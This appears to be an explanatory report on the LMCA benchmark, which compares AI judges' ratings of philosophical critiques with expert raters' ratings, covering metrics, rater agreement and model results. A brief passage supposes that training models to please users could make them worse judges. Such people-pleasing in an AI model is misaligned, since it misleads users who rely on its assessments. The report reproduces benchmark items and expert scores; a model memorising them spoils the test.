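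**Single issue** is 1 if the critique makes one objection and 0 if it clearly makes several independent ones.

The rater sets the **overall** score by multiplying strength by centrality and then adjusting the result. Insight and good writing might raise a score from 0.5 to 0.6. A perfect refutation in an unclear, padded text full of errors might get 0.5 instead of 1.

Another item shows how the scores relate to each other. The position is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, using public-housing quotas and, if those fail, compulsory relocation with compensation. The critique is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live, which planners should not override even for equality. Four raters gave the critique the scores below. All four also gave it 0 for dead weight and 1 for single issue.

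| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Correctness | Clarity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emery Cooper | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| Alex Kastner | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Chi Nguyen | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Every overall score is within 0.07 of the product of strength and centrality. Cooper and Oesterheld thought almost the same proportion of the critique was true, but Cooper thought it did more than twice as much damage. They disagreed about how far the objection was "priced in", meaning that anyone defending the position would obviously already know about it. For example, if someone recommends a policy for its advantages, a reply that policies can also have disadvantages should get a strength of 0.

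### Comparing a grader with the experts

To test an AI judge, researchers give it the same critiques and measure how far its scores are from the experts'. The average squared difference is an obvious measure, but it can favor judges that avoid extreme scores. Suppose the experts gave only 0s and 1s, and a judge could tell which was which 80% of the time. If it also answered 0 or 1, its average squared error would be 0.20. If it answered 0.17 or 0.83 instead, its error would fall to 0.16, though it would be no better at telling good critiques from bad ones. A judge that understood very little might get its lowest error by giving nearly every critique 0.5.

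Cooper and colleagues therefore use a measure that depends only on how the judge orders critiques of the same position. They call it the weighted pairwise ranking error. If the experts' overall scores for two critiques are r₁ and r₂, and r₁ is higher, the judge's error is

- 0 if it also prefers the first critique,
- r₁ − r₂ if it prefers the second,
- half of r₁ − r₂ if it rates them equally.

They average these errors over the pairs for each position, and then over positions. A judge that reverses two critiques with expert scores of 0.45 and 0.43 loses only 0.02, which is sensible because such a small difference may be noise. A judge that reverses critiques with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 loses 0.8.

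This measure ignores how generous the judge is. That is fine for finding the better of two critiques, but someone who wants to know whether a model can write a very strong critique needs a judge's 0.9 to mean roughly what an expert's 0.9 means. Cooper and colleagues' second measure, a weighted loss, compares the scores themselves. With Δ standing for the difference between the judge's score and the expert's, it is

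0.5·|Δ overall| + 0.2·|Δ (strength × centrality)| + 0.1·|Δ correctness| + 0.1·|Δ clarity| + 0.05·|Δ dead weight| + 0.05·|Δ single issue|.

If the expert gave the critique less than 0.5 for clarity, the loss is 0.5·|Δ overall| + 0.5·|Δ clarity|. It leaves out the other scores because they mean little when the expert can't understand the critique.

If Oesterheld were the judge of the housing critique and Cooper the expert, Oesterheld's loss would be 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.225. The first two terms contribute 0.22 of that. Since the overall score starts from strength and centrality, a judge does well on this measure mainly by agreeing with the expert about how far a critique refutes the position it targets.

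The published LMCA scores now use a simpler measure. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, each score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. The other six scores therefore affect a model's published result only through the overall ratings.

Results also depend on the instructions given to the judge. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a test in which researchers outside the LMCA team had models rate 747 human-written critiques on all seven scores. Cooper and colleagues had not released their prompt, so the researchers wrote one from the rubric. They warn that their losses can be compared with each other but not with the published ones.

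### What the rubric rewards

The rubric's treatment of bland and overreaching text is easiest to see in an example. Take the position that a free choice requires the ability to choose otherwise, that nobody has this ability if determinism is true, and that determinism therefore rules out free will. Here is an invented bland critique:

> This argument doesn't engage with the nuanced complexities of free will. Much depends on what we mean by the ability to choose otherwise.

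One that makes a qualified objection:

> A free choice may not require the ability to choose otherwise. Suppose a man stays in a room because he is enjoying the conversation, unaware that the door is locked. He couldn't have left, but he seems to have stayed freely.

And one that overreaches:

> This argument is hopeless, and most philosophers reject it. A man who stays in a room to enjoy the conversation, unaware that the door is locked, stays freely even though he couldn't have left. Besides, neuroscience has proved that the brain isn't deterministic.

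The bland critique would get an overall score close to 0. Cooper and colleagues count a complaint about "nuanced complexities" as dead weight unless the critic says which complexities matter and why. The critique's second sentence is true, but any defender of the argument would already know it. The critique might still score close to 1 for correctness, because it makes only weak claims, which are unlikely to be false. A grader who looked only at correctness would therefore reward blandness, much like one who scored conclusions only for plausibility.

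The other two critiques rest on the same example, so they should get the same scores for strength and centrality. Raters treat "X may be false" and "X is false" as attacks on the same claim, and they score strength by the reasons given, regardless of how confident the critic sounds. The word "may" in the qualified critique and the word "hopeless" in the overreaching one therefore don't affect the strength scores. The appeal to what most philosophers think also adds no strength, even if it is accurate.

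The overreaching critique loses marks for correctness, because neuroscience hasn't proved what it claims. The claim is also irrelevant, since the position is about what would follow if determinism were true. These faults lower the overall score too, but under the rubric the rater decides by how much. Based on the rubric's guidance for a perfect refutation buried among errors, the critique might keep about half of the score it would otherwise have earned, while the bland critique keeps almost none.

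So the rubric gives bland critiques lower scores than overreaching ones, as long as the overreaching critique contains a good argument. A bold assertion with no argument scores badly. For example, if the position is that only 10% of people have some property and that this isn't many, the reply "Actually, 10% is quite a lot" should get a low score unless the critic explains why 10% is a lot in that context.

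A critique with one correct argument normally gets the same strength and centrality scores as if it had made only that argument, even if nine-tenths of it consists of wrong arguments. An expert who can pick out the correct argument wastes little more than time, but a reader who can't may believe one of the wrong ones. Training a model to maximise only strength and centrality would encourage it to list every objection it could think of, and only the other scores would discourage this.

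The rubric may also favor bland answers when they are positions rather than critiques. LMCA grades critiques, but an AI answer to an open question is usually closer to a position, and the rubric's rules of interpretation protect positions that claim little. If a position says only that the single transferable vote, a ranked voting system, resists tactical voting better than first-past-the-post, the objection that it elects more extreme candidates gets 0 for centrality, because the position never said the system was better overall. And if a position has two equally plausible meanings, a critique that refutes only one of them should get a very low score. If graders scored answers by how well they withstood the strongest critiques, an answer saying only that there are important considerations on both sides of the free will debate would do very well, because it makes almost no claims to refute.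 Using LMCA's method on whole answers would therefore require a separate measure of how much each answer says.

The rater's own opinions also affect the scores. Some positions depend on a contentious view, such as that God exists, and some critiques simply reject that view. To score such a critique for strength and correctness, the rater has to take a side. The locked-room example raises a milder version of the problem, because it persuades only readers who feel that the man stayed freely. For claims about what is intuitive, raters combine their own reaction with a guess about the average person's.

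### Grading by checklist or by persuasiveness

MoReBench is a benchmark of moral dilemmas for which philosophers wrote lists of 10 to 30 criteria each. An AI judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and important criteria carry more weight. A response can therefore gain marks by mentioning more considerations, whereas an LMCA critique can earn full marks with a single decisive point. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) object that moral reasoning isn't a matter of listing as many considerations as possible, and that leaving some out of an open-ended answer doesn't show incompetence.

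They also had models write the lists themselves. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the best model's lists covered 89% of what the philosophers included, and those of Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81%. In ordinary responses to the same dilemmas, the two models scored 71% and 54%. Even a weak model can apparently list most of the relevant considerations when asked, so a checklist may reveal little about whether a model can tell which ones are decisive.

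Researchers often treat persuasiveness as part of argument quality too. The scheme in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) has a logical dimension, a dialectical one for whether the argument helps to resolve a disagreement, and a rhetorical one for whether it can persuade its audience. The rhetorical dimension includes emotional appeal and the speaker's credibility. LMCA's raters don't count either toward an argument's strength, which makes sense if the aim is to find out whether an argument is good, because an overreaching answer can be very persuasive.

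### Limits of the dataset

LMCA depends heavily on Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of its 1,461 critiques. There are only 679 more ratings than critiques, so at least 782 critiques, more than half, have just one rating. A high score on LMCA therefore mostly shows that a judge matches Cooper's ratings, although these agree fairly well with her colleagues' ratings.

The bad critiques may also have a recognisable style. Models wrote most of the weak ones, so a judge could improve its score by marking down anything that sounds like a model. An untrained judge can instead overrate model-written critiques. In one test in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Qwen 3.6-27B rated 100 critiques that the expert had scored at 0.1 or below. It gave at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones. It may have mistaken fluent, confident prose for good reasoning. The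 earlier filtering may also have contributed, since it tended to let through critiques that AI judges overrate.

After the researchers trained Qwen on the expert ratings, it scored none of those critiques 0.9 or higher. To check whether it had only learned to give low scores to a certain style, they tested it on rewritten versions of critiques it had not seen in training. It still outperformed the untrained model. This rules out simple reliance on the original wording, though some superficial clues might survive a rewrite.

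Finally, few positions have a good spread of strong and weak critiques. The ranking error can only compare critiques of the same position, and in the original paper it used 255 of the 442 positions. The dataset has since grown from about 2.2 to 2.6 critiques per position. Adding weak critiques wouldn't help much. If a position has one good critique and many poor ones, the judge's main task is to find the good one, but under most measures part of its score would depend on the exact marks it gave the poor ones.

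### How universities mark philosophy

University philosophers have long had to mark essays without agreeing on the conclusions, and their rubrics give more credit for interesting positions. In the University at Buffalo's *Undergraduate Grading Rubrics*, the best kind of thesis is "easily identifiable, interesting, plausible, novel, sophisticated and clear". The rubric gives no weights for interest and plausibility, so each marker has to decide how to grade a wild but interesting thesis against a bland but plausible one.

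Buffalo's markers score the argument separately from the thesis, and they give top marks only to students who anticipate counterarguments and deal with them effectively. A student who mentions counterarguments without rebutting them is rated "needs improvement". An essay that only presents both sides of a debate would therefore lose marks.

In the University of Tartu's *Philosophy MA Thesis Grading Criteria* (2025), the ideal thesis defends a position instead of merely presenting one, and an almost entirely descriptive thesis gets a D. Students don't have to settle the main question. Raising an interesting new question, drawing a useful distinction or mapping out the possible views also counts as a contribution.

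These rubrics differ most from LMCA on novelty. An LMCA critique can get full marks for strength even if the rater already knew the objection. Under the University of Cambridge's *Criteria for Marking of MPhil Essays and Dissertations*, students can show originality by developing new arguments "even if these do not ultimately work". In LMCA, a new argument that failed to weaken its target would get a strength of 0, and a rater who found it insightful could raise its overall score only a little.

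## How far expert graders agree with one another

The plan to grade arguments instead of conclusions depends on experts agreeing more about the arguments. They certainly disagree about the conclusions. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports on a survey sent in 2020 to 7,685 philosophers, about four-fifths of them in six mainly English-speaking countries. In all, 1,785 (23%) completed it. Respondents could accept a view, lean towards it, combine several views or write in their own.

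The table below covers three of the questions. In Newcomb's problem, you can take only a closed box, or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In the teletransporter case, a machine destroys your body and builds an exact copy elsewhere from new matter, and the question is whether you survive.

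| Question | Accept or lean towards | Other | Chance that two respondents favour the same listed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free will | Compatibilism 59%, libertarianism 19%, no free will 11% | 11% | 40% |
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes 39%, one box 31% | 30% | 25% |
| Teletransporter | Death 40%, survival 35% | 25% | 28% |

Libertarians in this debate believe that people have free will and that they couldn't have it if determinism were true. The last column is the sum of the squared shares of the listed views. In normative ethics, only 37% supported the most popular theory, virtue ethics, even though respondents could endorse more than one. Respondents do agree broadly on some questions, with about 80% accepting that there is an external world and that we can know about it.

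According to PhilPeople's *Free will*, only 4.6% of respondents were agnostic or undecided about free will, and 1% thought there was no fact of the matter. So most philosophers, asked for their own view, would not just say that thoughtful people disagree, though that is true. Their views also change slowly. In the departments that allow a comparison, support for compatibilism rose from 59.1% in 2009 to 62.8% in 2020.

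Bourget and Chalmers don't recommend that graders treat the majority view as the correct answer. They say it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth, and they don't claim that their survey results are a guide to it.

### Two experts, one critique

Cooper and colleagues compared their own ratings of the same critiques in LMCA to find out how well experts agree about arguments. They used the weighted loss, which is 0 when two raters give identical scores and 1 when the scores are as far apart as possible. The table shows how far three other experts and GPT-5 were from Emery Cooper's first ratings of the same critiques. GPT-5 was the best model the team tested in September 2025.

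| Second rater | Critiques | Second rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 ± 0.016 | 0.208 ± 0.018 |
| Alex Kastner | 127 | 0.159 ± 0.023 | 0.204 ± 0.033 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 ± 0.024 | 0.211 ± 0.026 |

Each expert was closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was, although Kastner's margin of error overlaps with GPT-5's. The weakest model on this measure, GPT-4.1 nano, had a loss of 0.433 over 933 critiques. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the top models were beginning to approach expert performance.

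The experts agree most when a critique clearly succeeds or clearly fails. One position is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" is one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs and that all of her beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique is that the second premise is a moral claim, because it implies, among other things, that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same three experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

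Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether anyone can derive an "ought" from an "is". The raters could still agree on these two critiques, because they only had to find where the moral claim enters one short argument.

### What discussion changed

Cooper and colleagues also ran a closer test on a random set of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four experts rated all 52, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth rated 23. At first, none of them saw the others' scores, and Cooper didn't know which critiques were in the test. The raters then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours over two meetings, and also in writing. They were told to change a score only for reasons about the texts themselves, not just because others disagreed.

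The team calculated a loss for each rater, which measures how far their ratings were from the average of everyone's final ratings. Over the whole test set, the experts' losses were between 0.081 and 0.127 for their first ratings and between 0.058 and 0.069 for their final ratings. GPT-5's loss was 0.169. On the critiques that all six experts rated, the experts' losses were between 0.064 and 0.149 for their first ratings and between 0.044 and 0.065 for their final ratings. GPT-5's loss on these critiques was 0.153, slightly higher than the highest loss for an expert's first ratings.

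The experts did better at ranking critiques of the same position. The weighted ranking error of their first ratings, measured against the final average, was between 0.007 and 0.024. GPT-5's was 0.068, but with a margin of error of 0.07, so this small test can't show that its rankings were worse.

Only some of the raters' disputes were about whether an argument worked. Most of the large initial disagreements came from reading the texts differently, or from different views about how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. Such disagreements arose even when a text's author was among the raters. Raters debated whether one position, a blog post by Oesterheld about probability and decision-making, had one main conclusion or several. A critique of one of its premises is much more central on some readings than on others. Large differences in the correctness scores often arose because raters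 had misjudged by eye what proportion of a critique's claims were true, and they usually resolved these differences easily.

After discussion, the raters narrowed the vast majority of their large disagreements to 0.3 or less, though 0.3 is still a wide gap on a scale from 0 to 1. Cooper and colleagues found that when two strength scores fell between about 0.2 and 0.8 and differed by less than 0.3, the raters sometimes couldn't explain the difference. Near the ends of the scale, even the difference between 0.01 and 0.1 usually had a clear explanation. The ratings are therefore reliable for separating good critiques from bad ones, but the difference between a 0.4 and a 0.6 is weak evidence that one critique is stronger.

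The raters largely agreed about the strength of one critique, even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. Cooper and colleagues hoped for this pattern. But the test didn't measure how much the same raters disagreed about conclusions in general, so it can't show how much rating arguments instead of conclusions increased agreement.

Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. In one, the raters still found each other's interpretations implausible. The second was about how far the critique of compulsory ethnic mixing in housing had already been taken into account, and the third was about whether an imagined case was intuitively convincing.

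### The critique about poverty and freedom

The position in that third dispute is that lacking money doesn't make people less free, only less able to use their freedom. On this view, freedom depends on how other people have treated someone, so a person becomes unfree only when somebody actively interferes.

The critic compares two people. One was born without legs. The other's legs were removed right after birth by a government that picks people at random for this. Both have lived with the same constraint for almost their entire lives, and neither could do anything about it. According to the position, only the second is unfree to walk around. The critic finds this counterintuitive and concludes that freedom depends on a person's situation, however it came about, which would mean that poverty can limit freedom.

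| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Correctness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emery Cooper | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Alex Kastner | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Chi Nguyen | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

All four graders thought the critique attacked something essential to the position. They differed on whether the comparison works, which depends on how a reader reacts to the case. Some readers feel that two people who can do exactly the same things must be equally free. Others feel that the government has taken away the second person's freedom while the first has only had bad luck, so for them the case supports the position it was meant to refute.

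A rater's reaction to the comparison affects both the strength score and the correctness score. It affects strength because that score measures how much the comparison weakens the position. It affects correctness because the critique claims that the position's verdict is counterintuitive, and the rubric tells raters to judge such claims partly by their own intuitions. So one difference in intuition can look like two separate faults in the critique.

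This intuition is also very close to the conclusion in dispute. Someone who already thinks that only interference limits freedom will probably see a difference between the two people. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that raters' intuitions often correlate with their views about the conclusion, though they found that this caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation did. The mark for an AI answer that relies on an imagined case may therefore depend on who grades it, even if the graders have a careful rubric and time to talk.

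### Whether agreement shows accuracy

The discussions could have brought the ratings closer together by correcting mistakes or by getting people to compromise. One result favours the first explanation, because it suggests that many of Cooper's first scores were slips she could find on her own. Before the discussion, and before seeing any other person's scores, she rechecked most of her ratings, which reduced her distance from the eventual average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could see the best AI judges' ratings while rechecking, but felt that they helped much less than checking again did.

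These slips matter when researchers use one expert's ratings to test a model. If the final average is correct, a perfect judge that always gave it would still have a loss of 0.126 against Cooper's first ratings, or 0.079 against her rechecked ones. GPT-5's loss against her first ratings was 0.206, and some of that may be due to her errors.

The comparison with GPT-5 also somewhat favours the experts. Unlike GPT-5, each expert could argue for their views in the meetings and had their final ratings included in the average that the team treats as the standard.

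Agreement is better evidence when people reach it separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that if disagreement from many equally competent people should lower your confidence, their agreement should probably raise it. But if six people have spent hours persuading one another, their matching scores are not six independent opinions. The first ratings are therefore the fairer measure of how well experts agree, even if the final ones are better estimates of how good each critique is.

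Examiners can also agree on a mark after discussion without resolving their disagreement. Roger White, a philosopher at Leeds, became worried about this in his department, where two examiners marked each exam script and then agreed on a mark. A colleague, Timothy Potts, analysed three years of marks. White reports in *Double Marking versus Monitoring Examinations* that in most cases the agreed mark was simply the average of the original two. Sometimes one examiner systematically deferred to the other.

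Writing from memory, long afterwards, White described three patterns in examiners' marks. Most often, the examiners differed consistently, for example because one was more generous. Next most often, their marks were almost identical. The least common pattern was the most troubling, because the two sets of marks had no intelligible relation. In one such batch the correlation was negative, so scripts that one examiner marked highly tended to get low marks from the other. Averaging then gave almost everyone a middling mark. If one of the examiners was right, the best students got lower marks than they deserved and the weakest got higher ones.

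A majority can also miss what a single grader notices. *Judgment calls* (Attwood, 2008) describes how *Times Higher Education* asked ten philosophers at British universities to mark the same first-year essay on Descartes's arguments that the mind is distinct from the body. Eight gave it between 53 and 66 out of 100, averaging 59.5. A ninth gave it 17 out of 20 and called it a good upper-second, the second-highest class of British degree, while the tenth gave it zero.

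The zero came from the only marker who noticed that the student had paraphrased long passages from a well-known textbook. Plagiarism software had also missed the paraphrasing, and a senior lecturer at Leeds called the zero "an astute bit of marking". Some of the other markers, once told, still thought zero was too harsh for a first-year student who had cited the book elsewhere. A statistical check of the ten marks would have identified the marker who noticed the paraphrasing as the unreliable one.

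The LMCA raters are also a small and fairly close group. Four of the six wrote the paper, and philosophers with other training might read the same critiques differently. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have disagreed more over intuitions and conclusions. Daily Nous' *Quality Control, Methodological Bias, and Persistent Disagreement in Philosophy* presents work by the philosophers Joel Katzav and Krist Vaesen on a broader version of this worry. They accept that mainstream analytic philosophers widely agree about how to do philosophy. But they argue that nobody has shown that any approach reliably answers substantive philosophical questions, so there is no good reason to prefer the mainstream's standards. A high level of agreement within LMCA may partly reflect shared training. Finding out how much would require philosophers from several traditions to apply the rubric to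 the same critiques.

### Marking law examinations

Researchers have studied the marking of law exams more thoroughly than the marking of philosophy. Lawyers, like philosophers, often disagree about the right answer to a hard case. German examination law deals with this much as LMCA does. Nagl (2026) explains in *SoK* that an examiner must not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons. A defensible solution with weaker arguments may earn fewer points.

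Nagl reviews several studies of how well human examiners agree. In one, 17 American law professors marked the same essays in 1968 without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, measured by the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the essays rather than between the graders. The average grade of all 17 professors had a reliability of 0.96.

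The second figure follows from the first. If one grader has a reliability of r, and the graders' errors are independent, the average of k graders has a reliability of

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

With r = 0.58, the combined scores of two graders have a reliability of 0.73, those of four graders 0.85 and those of 17 graders 0.96. If one grader already has a reliability of 0.9, a second raises it only to 0.95. This helps explain why researchers disagree about the value of a second grader. The British government's *Review of double marking research* found strong evidence in studies from the 1940s to the 1980s that double marking is more reliable than single marking, but only a slight advantage in the few more recent studies.

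A reliability of 0.96 means that another panel of 17 similar professors would give nearly the same average grades, but those grades could still be wrong. Nagl notes that law grades tend to rise with the length of an answer, legible handwriting and legal jargon. If every professor on a panel favors long answers, averaging their grades won't remove that bias. The formula also assumes that the graders are looking for the same qualities, which White's least compatible pairs of examiners clearly weren't.

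German studies found similar problems. In one, 15 or 16 examiners marked each of 15 scripts from a beginners' mock exam, using a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average. In another, three reviewers who marked independently had a single-grader reliability of 0.63.

Graders agree more when their instructions are more detailed. In a mock exam in German public law, the spread between graders was 5.25 points without a point scheme and 2.94 points with one. In a study of Thai bar exam essays, agreement among three examiners was 0.36 on a scale that, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance. It was 0.75 where the grading rules were explicit. Open philosophical questions often resemble the cases the rules didn't cover, because nobody can list all the good arguments in advance.

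Asking graders for comparisons instead of scores may also help. In one study, researchers prompted AI models to answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and practising lawyers judged the answers. When the lawyers chose the better of two answers, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended one, compared with 0.15 when they scored answers with a rubric. Nagl cautions that the better answers in this study were better in every respect. Comparisons may be much harder with real answers, which are often better in one way and worse in another.

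Journal referees also disagree, in the humanities as in the sciences, and some critics have called for an end to review before publication. In an article summarised in Aarhus University's *New article by Brad Wray*, the philosopher Brad Wray argues that these critics put too much emphasis on agreement. An editor may even want two referees who notice different faults. But this defence of disagreement works only if someone reads the reports and weighs their reasons, so it doesn't help a researcher who turns two conflicting ratings into one number.

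### Order and framing effects

The evidence mostly suggests that philosophers are no better than other people at ignoring irrelevant features of moral puzzles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of hypothetical moral cases in different orders. The order affected all the groups by similar amounts. It also changed which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

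One pair of cases involves a runaway vehicle that is about to kill five people. In the first case, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, you can stop it by pushing someone into its path. Participants who considered the pushing case first were more likely to judge the two actions morally equivalent.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* describes a follow-up study of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The study varied the order of cases and the wording of a choice between two programmes for a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. People tend to choose the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives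 saved, and the gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths.

The philosophers showed substantial effects of both kinds, no smaller than those in the other group. Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other ways of describing the case, but this didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who reported a stable opinion or expertise on the issues in question.

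The results of a later experiment were slightly more favorable to philosophers. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. Framing affected both groups overall. The effect was somewhat larger for laypeople, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. When the scenarios were analyzed separately, framing significantly affected philosophers only in a choice like the one about the disease. Laypeople were also affected by whether a question mentioned five swimmers being saved or a fisherman being killed. Horvath and Wiegmann later conceded that this additional effect would not be significant if they corrected for testing several scenarios.

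All these experiments asked for verdicts about cases, and someone whose verdicts are swayed by wording may still be good at spotting a bad argument. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1991 study in which Deanna Kuhn found that philosophy graduate students were substantially better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. Evaluating arguments is closer to what LMCA's raters do. But some critiques, like the one about poverty and freedom, depend on a verdict about a case, and the experiments apply directly to those. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite evidence that philosophical experts' judgements about free will vary with their personalities.

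Order could affect LMCA more generally, because its raters normally see critiques of the same position one after another, and the critiques in the 52-item test had a fixed order. If a weak critique looks worse after a strong one, raters who read them in the same order would tend to make the same error and seem to agree more than they do. Shuffling the critiques separately for each rater would prevent this.

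## How closely AI judges match experts

### Scores on LMCA

In September 2025 Cooper and colleagues ranked 42 models as judges of LMCA's critiques, using Emery Cooper's ratings as the standard. They measured weighted pairwise ranking error, which penalises a judge for putting two critiques of the same position in the wrong order. GPT-5 came first with an error of 0.080, slightly less than half the 0.173 from random guessing. A random judge's error averages half the gap between two critiques' expert scores, so the average gap must have been about 0.35.

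Newer and larger models mostly did better at this grading, as they do on other tests. Claude Opus 4.1 had an error of 0.090, and the older GPT-4o had 0.146. Two small models, GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, did no better than chance. Cooper and colleagues had some reason to expect a less consistent pattern, because training a model to please its users could make it a worse judge, and safety training could make it reluctant to question widely accepted ideas.

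Extra reasoning time made little difference. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models in which only one model in each pair wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The reasoning model had lower error in six pairs, higher error in three, and the same error in one. Most differences were small compared with the margins of error. Their best guess is that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy. They still think longer reasoning can help, because models given rated examples in the prompt reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of their mistakes.

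The published LMCA scores are now correlations with the experts' ratings, on a scale where 100 would be a perfect match. Epoch AI gives the estimated ceiling as 85, because even a perfect judge would not match ratings that contain noise. If the noise is unrelated to the critiques' quality, a ceiling of 0.85 means real differences in quality account for about 72% of the variation in the ratings (0.85 squared). A model that scored well above 85 would probably have learned to predict the raters' personal habits as well as the quality of the arguments.

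In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, 73.6 ± 2.1 against an estimated ceiling of about 91. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and two other benchmarks make up 20% each. Even with full marks on the other two, Opus 5 would need 56 on LMCA to reach 73.6, so its LMCA score is probably at least that high. Cooper and colleagues say the best LMCA score is still well below 85. Top scores on the index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA to start saturating in about August 2027.

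General ability no longer predicts these scores as well. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash lead their companies' models on many outside tests, but none of them was its company's best on the index. Evaluators have also begun to use LMCA on later models. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the evaluation group METR included it in a preliminary assessment of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

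### What Claude Opus 4 got wrong about Aunt Dahlia

Average scores reveal little about the kinds of mistakes an AI judge makes. One of Claude Opus 4's largest errors was in rating a critique of the argument about Aunt Dahlia. The critique was that the first premise, which reports her belief that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, already contains an "ought".

| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Correctness | Overall |
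|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Emery Cooper | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Chi Nguyen | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

All four agreed that the objection would be fatal if it were right. Opus 4 even identified the premise as describing a belief, which defeats the objection. But it classed the premise as only "grammatically descriptive" and as one that "smuggles in normative content" through what Aunt Dahlia believes.

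Opus 4 confused reporting a claim with making it. Aunt Dahlia could believe that the moon is made of cheese, whatever it is actually made of. Similarly, someone who thinks that nobody has any moral obligations can accept that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie has one. The moral claim enters only with the second premise, that all her beliefs are true.

The mistake is easy to make because the critique correctly concludes that the argument fails to get an "ought" from an "is", and hiding an "ought" in a premise is a common way for such arguments to fail. Opus 4 mentioned this "well-known fallacy" and seems to have matched the critique to it without checking whether the premise actually contained a hidden "ought". A judge that graded only the critique's conclusion would have made the same mistake.

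Asking for seven separate scores didn't help, because a single misreading raised the strength, correctness and overall scores. Opus 4 also praised the critique as insightful and free of errors. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking very much. Most of Opus 4's long answer went through the rubric heading by heading, and only a few sentences dealt with whether the premise makes a moral claim.

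### Squared error and middling scores

How much a mistake like this counts against a judge depends on the measure. Against Cooper's ratings, Opus 4's weighted loss on the critique is 0.73, which is very high, but its ranking error might be 0. Another critique of the same argument correctly faults the second premise, and the experts rated it between 0.95 and 1. If Opus 4 rated that critique above 0.9, it ranked the two correctly.

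Average squared error is the most misleading of the obvious measures. Cooper and colleagues found that only a few frontier models beat a judge that gave every critique the dataset's average overall score, a bit over 0.3. Such a judge can't distinguish between critiques, so this result is due to the measure at least as much as to the models.

The reason is easiest to see in a formula. Let s be the standard deviation of the experts' scores (how widely they spread around their average), t the standard deviation of the judge's scores, r the correlation between the two sets, and b the difference between their averages. The judge's average squared error is

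b² + s² + t² − 2·r·s·t.

A judge that always gives the experts' average score has b = 0 and t = 0, so its error is s². A judge whose scores have the same average and spread as the experts' has an error of 2·(1 − r)·s², which equals s² at a correlation of 0.5 and is lower only if the correlation is higher. If the judge with a correlation of 0.5 moves all its scores halfway towards the average, its error falls to 0.75·s², although it is no better at telling good critiques from bad ones.

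A judge's error also grows if it grades more generously than the experts. Suppose s and t are both 0.3 and the correlation is 0.7. The judge's error is then 0.054, below the constant judge's 0.09. But if the judge's average is 0.6 and the experts' is 0.3, the error rises to 0.144, which is worse than the constant judge's, even though the correlation is still 0.7.

The 2025 results contain similar reversals, even though the weighted loss uses absolute differences instead of squared ones:

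| Judge | Ranking error | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
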